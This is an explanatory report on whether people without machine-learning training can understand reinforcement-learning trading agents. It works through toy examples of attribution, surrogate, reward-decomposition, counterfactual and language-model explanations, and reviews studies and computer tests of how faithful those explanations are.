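# Can people without machine-learning training understand reinforcement-learning trading agents, and how should that be tested?

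## What a trading agent does and what its user would need to understand

A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a computer program that has learned by trial and error when to buy, hold or sell. Developers supply past market data, a list of possible actions and a score to maximise, rather than writing the trading rules by hand. A training algorithm then adjusts the program over many simulated trades to raise that score. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) traces the idea to work that Moody and Saffell published in 2001, and covers 167 articles on its use in finance since 2017.

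Some developers now build such agents for ordinary savers. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes one that turns a goal typed in plain language into recommended trades. Its learned trading rule is stored in a neural network with roughly two million adjustable numbers in one part and 200,000 in each of four others. Nobody can work out the rule by reading these numbers, so developers add charts, scores and written reasons. Whether these additions let a person without machine-learning training understand the agent depends first on what there is to understand about it.

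### One trading loop over three days

Every such agent repeats the same loop. It receives a description of its situation, called the state, which includes prices, indicators calculated from prices, and what it currently owns. It then picks an action using its policy, the learned rule that maps each state to an action. The market moves, and the agent receives a number called the reward.

A simple trading agent might be allowed to own one share or none, and have to pay a fee of $0.10 per trade. Its reward each day is the change in the share's price by the next day if it owns the share, or zero if it doesn't, minus any fee. Training might produce a simple policy of owning the share while its price is below its ten-day average and owning nothing otherwise.

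| Day | Price | Ten-day average | Shares owned before | Action | Next day's price | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 0 | buy | 97 | −3.10 |
| 2 | 97 | 101 | 1 | hold | 101 | +4.00 |
| 3 | 101 | 100.5 | 1 | sell | 99 | −0.10 |

The agent bought at 100, sold at 101 and paid two fees, so it made 0.80 dollars. Training, however, usually maximises a weighted sum in which later rewards count for less. De la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, write this sum, the return, as

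$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ days after day $t$, $K$ marks the end of the period, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the three days give −3.10 + 0.9 × 4.00 + 0.81 × (−0.10), or about 0.42. With $\gamma = 0.7$ they give −0.35, which is worse than never trading at all. Same prices, same trades, and the verdict on the purchase flips with a setting that few users will ever see. Since the agent cannot know future prices, training looks for the policy whose return is highest on average over many possible futures.

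Research agents run this loop on a larger scale. Portelli (2026), in *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading*, trained four agents on the thirty large American companies in the Dow Jones index. The state consisted of the agent's cash and shares, along with prices and a set of indicators for every company. The reward was the day's percentage change in the portfolio's value, minus a 0.1% charge on whatever the agent traded. Two of the four agents used a discount factor of 0.99, at which a reward 69 trading days away counts for half as much as an immediate one. Each day the agents output a number between −1 and 1 for every company, which Portelli afterwards labelled "buy", "hold" or "sell", so a "hold" on a chart may be a small purchase.

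### Why a trade is harder to explain than a loan refusal

The purchase on day 1 is harder to explain than a bank's refusal of a loan. The bank makes one decision about one application, and an explanation can point to the applicant's income or debts, which the applicant can check. The purchase's own reward was a loss of 3.10, and the reason for making it was what owning the share would let the agent do on days 2 and 3. The sale on day 3 is even harder to explain. Its reward was −0.10 whatever the price did next, so the rewards don't show its benefit, which was avoiding a two-dollar fall. An explanation of the sale therefore has to compare it with what would have happened if the agent had kept the share.

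How badly the loan comparison fails depends on the agent's design. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) uses a reward equal to the position times the next price change, with no fees. An agent that sells short at 101 (sells a borrowed unit, to buy it back later) earns 1 if the price drops to 100. If trading is free and the agent's orders do not move the price, today's position does not constrain tomorrow's, and each day's choice can be more or less independent. Real accounts have fees, limited cash and taxes, which make each day's choice affect later ones.

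Researchers have done little work on explaining sequences of linked decisions. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Saulières suspects that the field was influenced by older methods for explaining classifiers, which are programs that assign each case to a category separately, as a loan model does with applications.

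Markets also change after training. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues cite this as a difference from games and robot control, where reinforcement learning became well known. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained agents on data from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on 2025 without further training. In the first half of 2025, when a tariff shock hit the market, agents given only prices and price indicators had an average Sharpe ratio (return divided by its variability) of 0.01. In the calmer second half, their average was 0.81, still well below the 1.76 from holding a fund that tracks the American market. The policies were the same in both halves, so a user who had memorized one would have known what the agent would do in the tariff shock but could still have been badly wrong about how well it would perform.

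Luck also makes a single profit or loss a poor measure of a decision. A purchase with a 60% chance of gaining $3 and a 40% chance of losing $2 gains $1 on average, but it still loses money four times in ten. A purchase with a 45% chance of gaining $2 and a 55% chance of losing $3 loses 75 cents on average, though it makes money nearly half the time. Loans have this problem too, since sound borrowers sometimes default, but a trading agent's user sees a new profit or loss every day and will be tempted to judge each decision by it.

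Chance affects an agent's results even before its first trade. Yang trained each design five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. In the first half of 2025, the five price-only agents lost 5.03% on average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. These figures imply that at least one of the five made money and at least one lost more than 10%, so a user who sees only one agent sees just one of the varied results that the same design can produce.

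In the long run, a user could perhaps skip the explanations and judge an agent by its results. If an agent has a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.8 and its returns are independent from year to year, its average return after $T$ years is $0.8\sqrt{T}$ standard errors above zero, so it takes a little over six years to reach the customary threshold of two. Pishehvar's main test covered 13 daily returns. For one version of the agent, the estimated lead over an equal split among the same ten stocks had a 95% interval from −2.8% to +9.6%, which Pishehvar rightly describes as not statistically significant. Over such a short period, a user has little besides an understanding of the agent to judge it by.

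### Two kinds of expertise

In this report, "non-expert" means a person without machine-learning training, whether or not they know finance. Both kinds of knowledge help in understanding a trading agent, and a person can have either without the other. A currency trader may know what the relative strength index is (a common indicator that compares recent gains with recent losses) but not what a score of 0.2 for that index on a chart means. A software engineer may know how such scores are produced but be unable to say whether buying after a three-day fall is sensible or reckless. The retail saver lacks both kinds of knowledge.

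Portelli's user study had twelve "novice" participants, but all of them needed some involvement in finance to take part, through a course, a job or trading experience. Five worked in financial services, and seven made trading decisions daily or weekly. Three were technology professionals, a category that included data science and AI, and three people said they had worked with explanation techniques like those being studied. These participants may be reasonable people to ask about a trading tool, but they are poor substitutes for someone opening a first brokerage account.

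Other work on explaining trading agents is meant for a narrower audience. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues want to make their agent interpretable for financial experts, and *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* offers its surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex policy, to a "domain expert". A study therefore has to report what its participants know about both finance and machine learning, for each person if possible. Otherwise, if participants misread a chart, nobody can tell whether they misunderstood the chart itself or the financial indicator it shows. Nor can anyone tell from a correct reading who else would understand the chart.

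### Four things a user might understand

"Understanding the agent" covers at least four different achievements. The three-day agent is simple enough to spell them out.

- What will it do next? If the price is 98, the average is 100 and the agent owns nothing, it will buy.
- Why did it do this? It bought on day 1 because the price was below the ten-day average. Had the average been 99, it would have stayed out.
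- What is it trying to achieve? That is, which reward did its developers set? Here it was profit after fees, with each day's delay costing a tenth of a reward's weight.
- When does it fail? In a long decline the price stays below its own recent average, so the agent buys early and holds all the way down.

A user can recite an agent's trading rule without realising how it would behave in a long decline, because that requires working out what the rule would do in a market that has not happened yet. Knowing the agent's goal is also not enough to predict its next trade, and the goal is often more complex than "profit". Hoque and colleagues describe a typical financial reward as a weighted sum that adds return and compliance with rules and subtracts risk and costs. Two agents with different weights may buy the same share at the same time and trade differently only when prices become volatile.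 In Portelli's agents, the reward during training was also scaled down when recent results had been volatile, a detail that a description such as "maximises daily return after costs" would miss.

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) sort explanation methods into three groups that roughly fit this list. Some methods identify the inputs that mattered for a single action. Others trace behaviour to the agent's objectives or to its experiences in training. The third group, which they describe as less studied, summarises behaviour over the long term, and they consider it critical for judging an agent's overall competence. A user would have to rely on these summaries to find the agent's failures and, to a large extent, to predict its behaviour.

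### The dashboard, and what happens at the confirm button

The user usually sees an explanation dashboard, a screen that shows the system's decisions with charts, rules or text meant to explain them. In Pishehvar's application, each recommendation appears on a card with the proposed action (buy, hold or sell), the change in the stock's share of the portfolio, a confidence score and a written rationale. One card, for the chipmaker Nvidia, includes a note that waiting 358 days would qualify the gain for long-term tax treatment. Another panel shows which of four specialist parts of the policy produced the advice, and a separate language-model agent can flag or block a trade. The application sends a trade to the broker only after the user reviews the card and confirms. Research dashboards tend to be more technical. Portelli's participants saw seven cards, each pairing a chart with text that a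 language model had written about the same content. Several charts showed feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a decision, and one showed a small decision tree.

Most of this material addresses why the agent did something, and less of it helps a user who wants to know when the agent fails. Users can misread even the confidence score, because it measures how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how likely that action is to make money.

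A person can come away from such a screen feeling well informed. Questionnaires measure this feeling, called felt understanding, by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I could follow how the model's decision process works". Comprehension is what the person can correctly predict, infer or detect about the agent, and measuring it takes questions with right answers. Portelli's study asked for ratings, preferences and comments, and told participants that there were "no right or wrong answers", so it provides evidence about felt understanding but not about comprehension. Many papers include no user study at all. Saulières found one in only 55 of 238.

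The difference matters because an explanation can be convincing without being true. Milani and colleagues warn about methods that produce plausible reasons after the fact, without basing them on how the agent actually decides. Such reasons may increase people's trust without justifying it.

Trust is an attitude that users can report in a questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, such as confirming a trade, overriding the advice or moving more money into the account. The two often go together, but a wary user may confirm every trade for lack of time, and a user who admires the agent may risk only fifty dollars. The kind of over-trust that matters for somebody's savings is relying on an agent more than its real performance warrants, and under-trust is relying on it less than that performance warrants. Pishehvar's application has no real users yet, but a planned pilot with 10 to 50 people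 trading modest sums of their own would log how often they confirm and override recommendations, which would measure reliance directly. A confirmation rate of 95% would still be hard to interpret by itself, because users could be sensibly delegating to a good agent or blindly accepting a bad one. To tell these apart, Pishehvar would need to know which recommendations were worth confirming when the user saw them, regardless of what the price did the next day.

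## How explanations of a trading agent are produced

The charts and sentences on a dashboard come from separate programs, which probe the agent, imitate it or search through its past behaviour. Each kind helps answer only some of a user's questions. Researchers have used several of these methods to build explanation systems for trading agents. None of the five teams whose systems are described below reports testing whether users understood the explanations.

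The three-day agent's one-line rule hardly needs explaining, so the examples here use a toy agent with two inputs. It can own one share or none. The first input, momentum, is the price's rise over the past ten days, on a scale from 0 (no rise) to 1 (a rise of 4% or more). The second, volatility, is the size of a typical daily price move, on a scale from 0 (1% or less) to 1 (3% or more). The agent combines the two inputs into a buy score and owns the share whenever the score is above 0.65.

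| | Volatility 0 | Volatility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Momentum 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Between these corners the score is $0.1 + 0.4m + 0.1v + 0.2mv$, where $m$ is momentum and $v$ is volatility. Today the price is up 4% over ten days and daily moves are around 3%, so the score is 0.8 and the agent buys. A real agent uses a large neural network instead of this formula.

### Feature attribution

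Feature attribution explains why the agent bought by dividing the agent's score for buying among the inputs. One way to divide it is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players who earned them.

Start from the score of 0.1, with neither input known, and reveal the inputs one at a time. If momentum comes first, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, so momentum adds 0.4 and volatility 0.3. If volatility comes first, the score goes from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.8, so volatility adds 0.1 and momentum 0.6. Averaging over the two orders gives momentum 0.5 and volatility 0.2. With the starting 0.1, these add up to 0.8. For any number of inputs, the same averaging gives input $i$ the value

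$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them without $i$, and $f(S)$ is the score when the program knows only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. With two inputs it is always one half. An agent with 20 inputs has just over a million possible groups, so SHAP, a family of programs for this calculation, usually estimates the values.

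To hide an input from an agent that always needs two, a program has to fill in a substitute, such as a typical value. The choice of substitute can change the explanation completely. The starting score of 0.1 assumed a flat, calm market. Suppose instead that the price has been climbing calmly for months and the developers take that as typical. The starting score is then 0.5, momentum gets 0 and volatility gets 0.3, so the chart now credits the same purchase to volatility instead of momentum.

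To use such a chart, a reader has to know what momentum and volatility are, and that the 0.5 is an amount of buy score above a baseline, not a probability or a sum of money. The values 0.5 and 0.2 also don't show how the inputs work together. Volatility adds 0.1 to the score in a flat market and 0.3 in a rising one, and the Shapley value averages these into one number. Charts covering many decisions can recover some of this information. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), which studies a controller for industrial compressed air, combines single-decision charts with overall averages and plots of each input's attribution against its value. For the toy agent, such a plot would show attributions for volatility ranging from 0.1 to 0.2 at the same high level of volatility, suggesting that something else also affects them.

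LIME makes many small changes to today's inputs, records the agent's output each time, and fits a simple model, often a straight-line one, to the results. Near today's inputs, the toy agent's score rises by about 0.6 per unit of momentum and 0.3 per unit of volatility. These numbers differ from the Shapley values because they describe the effect of a small change in today's inputs, whereas Shapley values divide the whole difference between the agent's score and a baseline score among the inputs. A dashboard that showed both without labeling them would seem to contradict itself.

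Gradient methods calculate the slopes directly from the network. A refinement called integrated gradients averages each slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to today's inputs $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + z(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dz$$

Here $F$ is the agent's output, and $z$ marks the calculation's position along the line. The slope for momentum rises from 0.4 in a flat, calm market to 0.6 in today's, and the slope for volatility rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The average slopes are 0.5 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods can give different values for a more complicated agent.

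All of these methods describe how the agent's output today depends on its inputs today. They don't show what the agent will do tomorrow, and a large attribution for momentum isn't evidence that buying on momentum makes money.

### Attribution in published trading systems

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning on Financial Stock Trading using SHAP*, Kumar, Vishal and Ravi (2022) explained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates a Q-value for each action. The Q-value is the return the agent can expect from taking that action now and following its policy afterwards. They trained the network on individual stocks from the Indian Sensex and the Dow Jones, with buying and selling as the only actions, and tested it on the year from June 2021. For each test day, a "waterfall" chart started at the model's average prediction, added a bar for each of the most influential of the preceding 30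 days, and ended at that day's predicted reward.

Such a chart explains the size of one prediction. The agent chooses between buying and selling by comparing their Q-values, so the chart doesn't show why it chose one over the other. In seven of the ten cases that Kumar and colleagues discuss, the predicted reward also had the opposite sign to the profit or loss that followed. For Bajaj Finance on August 11, 2021, the agent bought with a predicted reward of about −2,822, and the trade made money. In all ten cases, the written advice ("should buy", "should not sell") matches the trade's outcome, which nobody reading the chart on the morning of the trade could have known. Kumar and colleagues list the intended audience as "Experts, Executives".

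De la Rica Escudero and colleagues wanted explanations that an investor could check while the agent was trading. Their agent divided money among Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe, Sony and cash, using each stock's opening, high, low and closing prices as its 20 inputs. They trained it on data from 2015 to 2017, then applied SHAP, LIME and an overall ranking of inputs to its decisions in the trading period that followed. Apple's closing price ranked first. On one day, when the agent put 21% of the portfolio into Apple, LIME attributed much of that decision to Visa's high and Alibaba's closing price.

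De la Rica Escudero and colleagues imagine an investor who is puzzled by a similar chart, in which Alibaba's price is a reason to buy Apple. The investor then remembers that good news about Alibaba's quarterly results lifted technology shares generally, and finds the agent's sensitivity reassuring. But the agent's inputs contained only prices, so the investor supplied the news and the economic reasoning. A person who knows finance well may be especially good at inventing a story for an attribution that is an accident of training. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues leave studies of how real investors interpret the charts to future work.

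Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, used attribution to explain an agent's results rather than its individual trades. They trained two agents on the Dow Jones companies with four technical indicators and used integrated gradients to calculate how much weight each agent gave each indicator each day. They then fitted a linear model using the actual returns to find which weights would have been best in hindsight. Over 20-day horizons, the two agents' weights had average correlations of 0.09 and 0.078 with the hindsight weights, while those of four conventional prediction methods had correlations slightly below zero.

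Guan and Liu conclude that the agents traded better because they were better at predicting several steps ahead. The better agent earned 35% a year in a test period when the Dow earned 31.2%. These results only weakly support the explanation. A correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and each day's correlation compares only four numbers with four others. Someone deciding whether to confirm a trade would learn nothing about that trade from this explanation.

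A fourth team, González Cortés, Onieva and colleagues (2024), built the explanation into the agent. In *Portfolio construction using explainable reinforcement learning*, they trained an agent to divide money among ten large French companies. Before the main network processes a company's data, an "attention" layer multiplies each input by a weight, and the user sees a chart of these weights over time. On test data, this agent returned 66.7%, compared with 62.6% for an equal split among the ten stocks and 59.1% for the same agent without the attention layer, so the added transparency did not reduce profit in this test.

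Attention weights are always positive and add up to one, so they don't show whether an input pushed the agent towards buying or selling. They also describe the network, not the market. González Cortés and colleagues blur the distinction when they take a large weight on one stock's trading volume as a sign that volume is a leading indicator for that stock. A reader without a finance background would be unlikely to notice that the weight doesn't support this conclusion.

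### Simple copies of the policy

A user who wants to predict what the agent will do next gets little help from attribution and more from a surrogate. To build one, the developer runs the agent through many market days, records the inputs and the action each time, and fits a small decision tree that predicts the action from the inputs. For the toy agent, the tree might first check whether the price has risen more than 3%, and then whether daily moves are above 2%. It would predict that the agent buys if both are true and stays out otherwise.

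Anyone who understands the two inputs can follow this tree without knowing any machine learning, but the tree only approximates the agent. If the price has risen 3.2% and daily moves are 2.2%, the tree predicts a purchase, but the agent's score is only 0.576 and it does not buy. If all combinations of momentum and volatility were equally common, the tree would match the agent 94% of the time, but nearly half of the purchases it predicted would not happen.

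A larger tree would copy the agent more accurately but be harder to read. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets the user limit the tree's size and set a target for how closely it must match the agent. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents a way to train a decision tree as the policy itself. In their tests, this method was competitive with methods that make a tree imitate a neural network. The tree cannot misrepresent the agent because it is the agent, but a policy that fits into a readable tree may be too simple for some markets.

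A copy also depends on what the agent did while the developer was recording it. In *ReShap* (2026), which builds simple policies from the recorded behaviour of game-playing agents, one Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action throughout its recorded run, and the attributions were close to zero. The same would happen with a trading agent recorded in a quiet quarter when it only held, and a tree fitted to that quarter would have a single branch marked "hold".

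Training a simple model to reproduce a complex one is also called distillation, and the simple model can be a weighted sum instead of a tree. The weighted sum that best approximates the toy agent's score is $0.05 + 0.5m + 0.2v$. It is never off by more than 0.05, and a reader can see from the weights that momentum counts for more than volatility. But it doesn't show that volatility matters three times as much when the price has been rising.

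In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli distilled a trading agent in this way. Ordinary imitation treats all mistakes alike. They argue that in trading most moments are quiet and it hardly matters whether the copy buys, while a few large price moves produce most of the profit. Their method therefore also uses the advantage, which is how much more return an action should bring than the agent's average behaviour in the same state:

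$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. Training pushes the copy towards actions with a high advantage, and a second term keeps its action probabilities close to the original's.

The original agent traded on data from a limit order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price. A conventional chart of input importance rated most of the inputs as important, so it was not much help. The linear copy depended on two of them. It bets on a price rise when the orders waiting to buy at the best price outnumber those waiting to sell, and on a fall when the opposite is true. A trader can understand that rule, question it and test it on other data.

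Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli call the linear policy's profits satisfactory next to the original's, but they show the gap only on a graph and don't state how much profit is lost for the sake of clarity. They also describe the rule as profitable when there are no trading costs. Order books change constantly, so an agent that followed the rule could trade very often, and fees might turn its profit into a loss. Users also can't tell from the rule when the original agent would depart from it.

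### Reward decomposition

The methods so far don't show what the agent stands to gain from an action. Suppose the toy agent's developers had trained it on a reward with three parts: profit, minus a penalty for risk, minus fees. Instead of learning one Q-value for each action, the agent can learn one for each part and add them up:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

where $c$ runs over the parts. Today's decision might then look like this.

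| Part of the reward | Buy now | Stay out today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | +3.00 | +1.20 | +1.80 |
| Risk penalty | −1.40 | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Fees | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | +1.40 | +0.60 | +0.80 |

An explanation can compare actions by their expected profit, risk and fees, showing, for example, that the agent buys because the extra profit outweighs the extra risk and fees. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) argues for this format because a person can tell from the totals how strongly the agent prefers an action, but not which rewards and penalties produced the preference.

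This table is easy to misread. The 3.00 is a discounted forecast of everything that follows the purchase, including later trades, and the 1.40 for risk is a penalty chosen by the developers, not an actual expense. Staying out today has a positive value only because the agent may buy tomorrow. The table also does not show which inputs led to these forecasts, and the forecasts can be wrong.

Developers usually have to choose the parts of the reward in advance. Milani and colleagues describe the designer doing this before the agent starts learning. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), reward decomposition was originally a way to make learning more efficient, because each part tends to depend on only some of the inputs. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits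 the reward by time, showing when the agent is expected to collect each part. That would matter to a saver who needs the money next month and sees that most of the profit is expected in six months.

Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a currency-trading agent whose reward has 11 parts and recorded the value of each part at every step. This record shows which rewards and penalties the agent has already received, while the table above forecasts future ones. With all 11 parts switched on, the agent returned 57.09% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.765 on its training data. Saidd makes no claim about other data.

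Saidd also found that adding penalties did not consistently improve results. A user who sees "drawdown penalty" (a penalty for falling below a previous peak) in a list of reward parts therefore shouldn't conclude that the agent is good at avoiding large losses. The list shows only what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the agent learned.

### Counterfactuals

A user who owns the share may want to know what would make the agent sell it. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have led to a different action. To find one, a program varies today's inputs slightly until the score drops to 0.65. It finds that the agent would have sold if the price had risen only 3%, or if daily moves had been only 2%. Both explanations are correct, so the developer has to choose which to show or how to rank them.

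These sentences require no knowledge of machine learning, and they give the user two thresholds that can help predict the agent's next move, at least while the market stays much as it is today. But momentum and volatility are calculated from the same prices, so changing one while holding the other fixed may describe a market that would hardly ever occur. The problem gets worse with dozens of indicators. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems (2026)* found that researchers had applied counterfactuals to reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

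Counterfactual advice to a rejected loan applicant can take the form "if you increase your income, you will be approved". *RACCER* (2023) adapts this idea to reinforcement learning by searching for alternatives that the agent could reach through its own actions with some certainty. A small saver and their agent cannot make the market calmer, so the counterfactuals the saver could act on concern how much cash the account holds, which shares it already owns and how much risk the saver has agreed to.

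That last kind changes the agent's goal instead of its inputs, a distinction that *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes from earlier work. For example, if the risk penalty in the reward table counted double, buying would be worth 0.00 and staying out 0.10, so the agent would stay out. This explanation is more useful to a saver than a fact about volatility, since it shows how close the decision was for someone a little more cautious. It is approximate, because an agent retrained with the doubled penalty would also behave differently later.

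An explanation of the sale on day 3 of the earlier example has to compare selling the share with keeping it. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) describes a way to make such a comparison. A program simulates the agent's policy and the user's alternative from the same starting point, then puts the differences in outcome into a sentence template. The simulation requires a model of how the world responds. Engineers can use physics to model a water tank, but simulated share prices are guesses, and the explanation can be no more accurate than they are. Past trades are easier to explain because the real prices are on record and a small order would hardly have changed them.

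### Replaying past episodes

A dashboard can also show what the agent did before in similar conditions. For today's purchase, it might list the last three times the price had risen about 4% with daily moves near 3%. It might show that the agent bought each time and made $2.10, lost $3.40 and made $0.60. Users only need to be able to read a price chart to understand the list. It helps them predict what the agent will do and, if it includes the losses, see where the agent fails. It does not explain why the agent bought, and three results are too few to separate skill from luck.

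*TREX* (2026) describes HIGHLIGHTS, a method that finds important states in an agent's history and extracts the moments around them as a summary. A common measure of importance is the gap between the Q-values of the best and worst actions, which is large when the agent estimates that its choice of action matters a lot. The selection therefore depends on the agent's own estimates. If the agent badly underestimates a crash, the gap there would not be large, and the summary could leave out the episode that a saver most needs to see.

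Other methods look for the training episodes that caused a decision. *TREX* describes training smaller policies without particular episodes and attributing any change in behaviour to the missing episodes. If a version of the toy agent trained without the crash of 2020 no longer bought today, the method would identify the crash as an influence. This is difficult with trading agents. Yang's results varied widely between training runs, so a change after one retraining could easily be chance. It is also uncertain whether people find such episodes helpful. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024) describes a replication with 20 people and a simple grid world, but the researchers judged their sample too small to settle the question.

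### Text written by a language model

A language model can turn all of these outputs into a paragraph, as Portelli's dashboard did for every chart. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also lets the user ask questions in ordinary language. One language model, the coordinator, selects feature attribution, a forecast of rewards or a counterfactual to suit the question, and runs the right program. A second, the explainer, describes the resulting charts in words. Three more write, check and repair code when a question requires a new rule for the agent to follow. Kim, Chen and colleagues tested the system on a simulation of four connected tanks, where the agent ran water pumps, rather than on trading.

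On 90 questions that Kim and colleagues had prepared, the best coordinator chose the right kind of explanation 97.5% of the time. This helps non-experts, who often don't know that "why did it buy?" and "what would have made it sell?" need different methods. The score measures only the choice of method, not whether the answer was true or whether anyone understood it. They judged the answers from examples and did not test users.

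Their treatment of vague requests shows how much can happen between a question and its answer. A user can ask how things would have gone if the agent had been more conservative, and the system translates the word into a number $\alpha$ that slows the agent's actions down:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Here $a_t^{\text{prev}}$ is the agent's original action at step $t$ and $a_t^{\text{new}}$ is the conservative one. If a trading agent originally went from no shares to 100 and stayed there, the conservative version with $\alpha = 0.3$ would hold 30 shares on the first day, 51 on the second, about 66 on the third, and eventually nearly 100. A pump operator may well mean this by "conservative", but a saver probably means owning less of a risky share, and would get a fluent answer to a question they didn't ask.

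Prose explanations can also omit a chart's qualifications or add information that wasn't in the chart. A language model given attributions of 0.5 for momentum and 0.2 for volatility might write that the agent bought because the share was climbing and "active trading supported the move". But the toy agent has no data on trading activity, and volatility is the size of the share's price moves. A fixed template could not make that mistake, though it would read less well. In *TalkToAgent*, the checking model looks for invented rules in the program code, but no equivalent check covers the explainer's sentences.

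## Computer tests of whether the explanations match the agent

A chart or a written reason can misdescribe the agent, and a user who sees only the dashboard cannot tell. Before showing an explanation to anyone, developers can check for such errors by computer. They measure its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the agent computes or does. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) assembled a standard set of these tests in *XRL-Bench*. They prefer these tests to human judgements partly because people tend to favour simple explanations and may rate an explanation highly because it is persuasive.

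In a master's thesis at the University of Malta, Portelli applied many of the tests to the four Dow Jones agents described earlier, using a test period from July 2020 to June 2021. The agents are named after their training algorithms, A2C, PPO, DDPG and TD3.

### Hiding the inputs that supposedly matter

If a chart is right about which inputs matter, hiding the inputs it ranks highest should change the agent's output a lot, while hiding the lowest should hardly change it. The toy agent from the previous section has a buy score of 0.8 in a rising, volatile market. Setting momentum to zero lowers the score to 0.2, and setting volatility to zero lowers it only to 0.5. This agrees with the chart that credited momentum with 0.5 and volatility with 0.2.

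But a second chart of the same purchase treated a calm, rising market as typical, and credited momentum with 0 and volatility with 0.3. If the test also takes its replacement values from that market, hiding momentum doesn't change the score and hiding volatility lowers it by 0.3. So the two charts contradict each other, but each passes when tested with its own replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods also changed with the replacement value, and considers such tests unreliable in their current state.

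A test that hides inputs, like a counterfactual, can create a market that could not exist. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) warns that altering medical images can similarly produce inputs unlike the training data. It treats these tests as complementary evidence rather than a definitive measure.

Another check, which takes less computation, is whether the attributions and the starting score add up to the agent's score, as they do for the toy agent. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make them add up pass automatically. A chart with the numbers for momentum and volatility swapped would also pass, because the total would be the same.

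In Xiong and colleagues' version of the test, a program hides more and more of the top-ranked inputs and records how often the agent still picks the same action, then does the same with the bottom-ranked inputs. Six of the seven attribution methods they tried on Flappy Bird failed, because the agent kept its action more often when the top-ranked inputs were hidden than when the bottom-ranked ones were. This agent does nothing about ten times for every flap, which makes its rare flaps hard to explain. The trades of an agent that holds on most days could be hard to explain for the same reason.

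Portelli used SHAP's ranking to hide inputs from a simple stand-in model, not from the trading agents themselves. The stand-in had learned to predict whether each agent would buy, hold or sell. The table gives the share of test days on which the stand-in matched the agent, averaged over different numbers of hidden inputs.

| Agent | Nothing hidden | Important inputs hidden | Random inputs hidden | Unimportant inputs hidden |
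|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 54.0% | 42.9% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| DDPG | 50.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| TD3 | 47.6% | 51.8% | 46.1% | 51.3% |

If the rankings were good, the figures would rise from the "important" column to the "unimportant" one. They clearly do for PPO. For A2C, the order is right but the figures differ by less than one percentage point. For DDPG and TD3, the stand-in did slightly better without the "important" inputs than with everything visible. The Portelli abstract reports "expected masking behaviour", but that fairly describes only PPO, one of the four agents. Since the stand-in matched the agents only about half the time, even PPO's result partly reflects the stand-in.

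### Changing the inputs slightly

A program can also add a little random noise to the top-ranked inputs, instead of hiding them, and measure how far the agent's output moves. In the game Lunar Lander, the two kinds of test favoured different explanation methods. Of the seven methods that Xiong and colleagues compared, a version of SHAP came first on both hiding tests and fifth on both noise tests, while a version of LIME did the reverse. A developer can therefore make either method look best by reporting only one kind of test.

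Small changes can also reveal whether the explanation itself is stable. A user would have reason to worry if the bars on a chart rearranged themselves every time a price moved by a cent. Leaving out a safeguard against division by zero, the measure that Xiong and colleagues use is

$$\text{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert (e_x - e_{x'})/e_x \right\rVert}{\left\lVert (x - x')/x \right\rVert}$$

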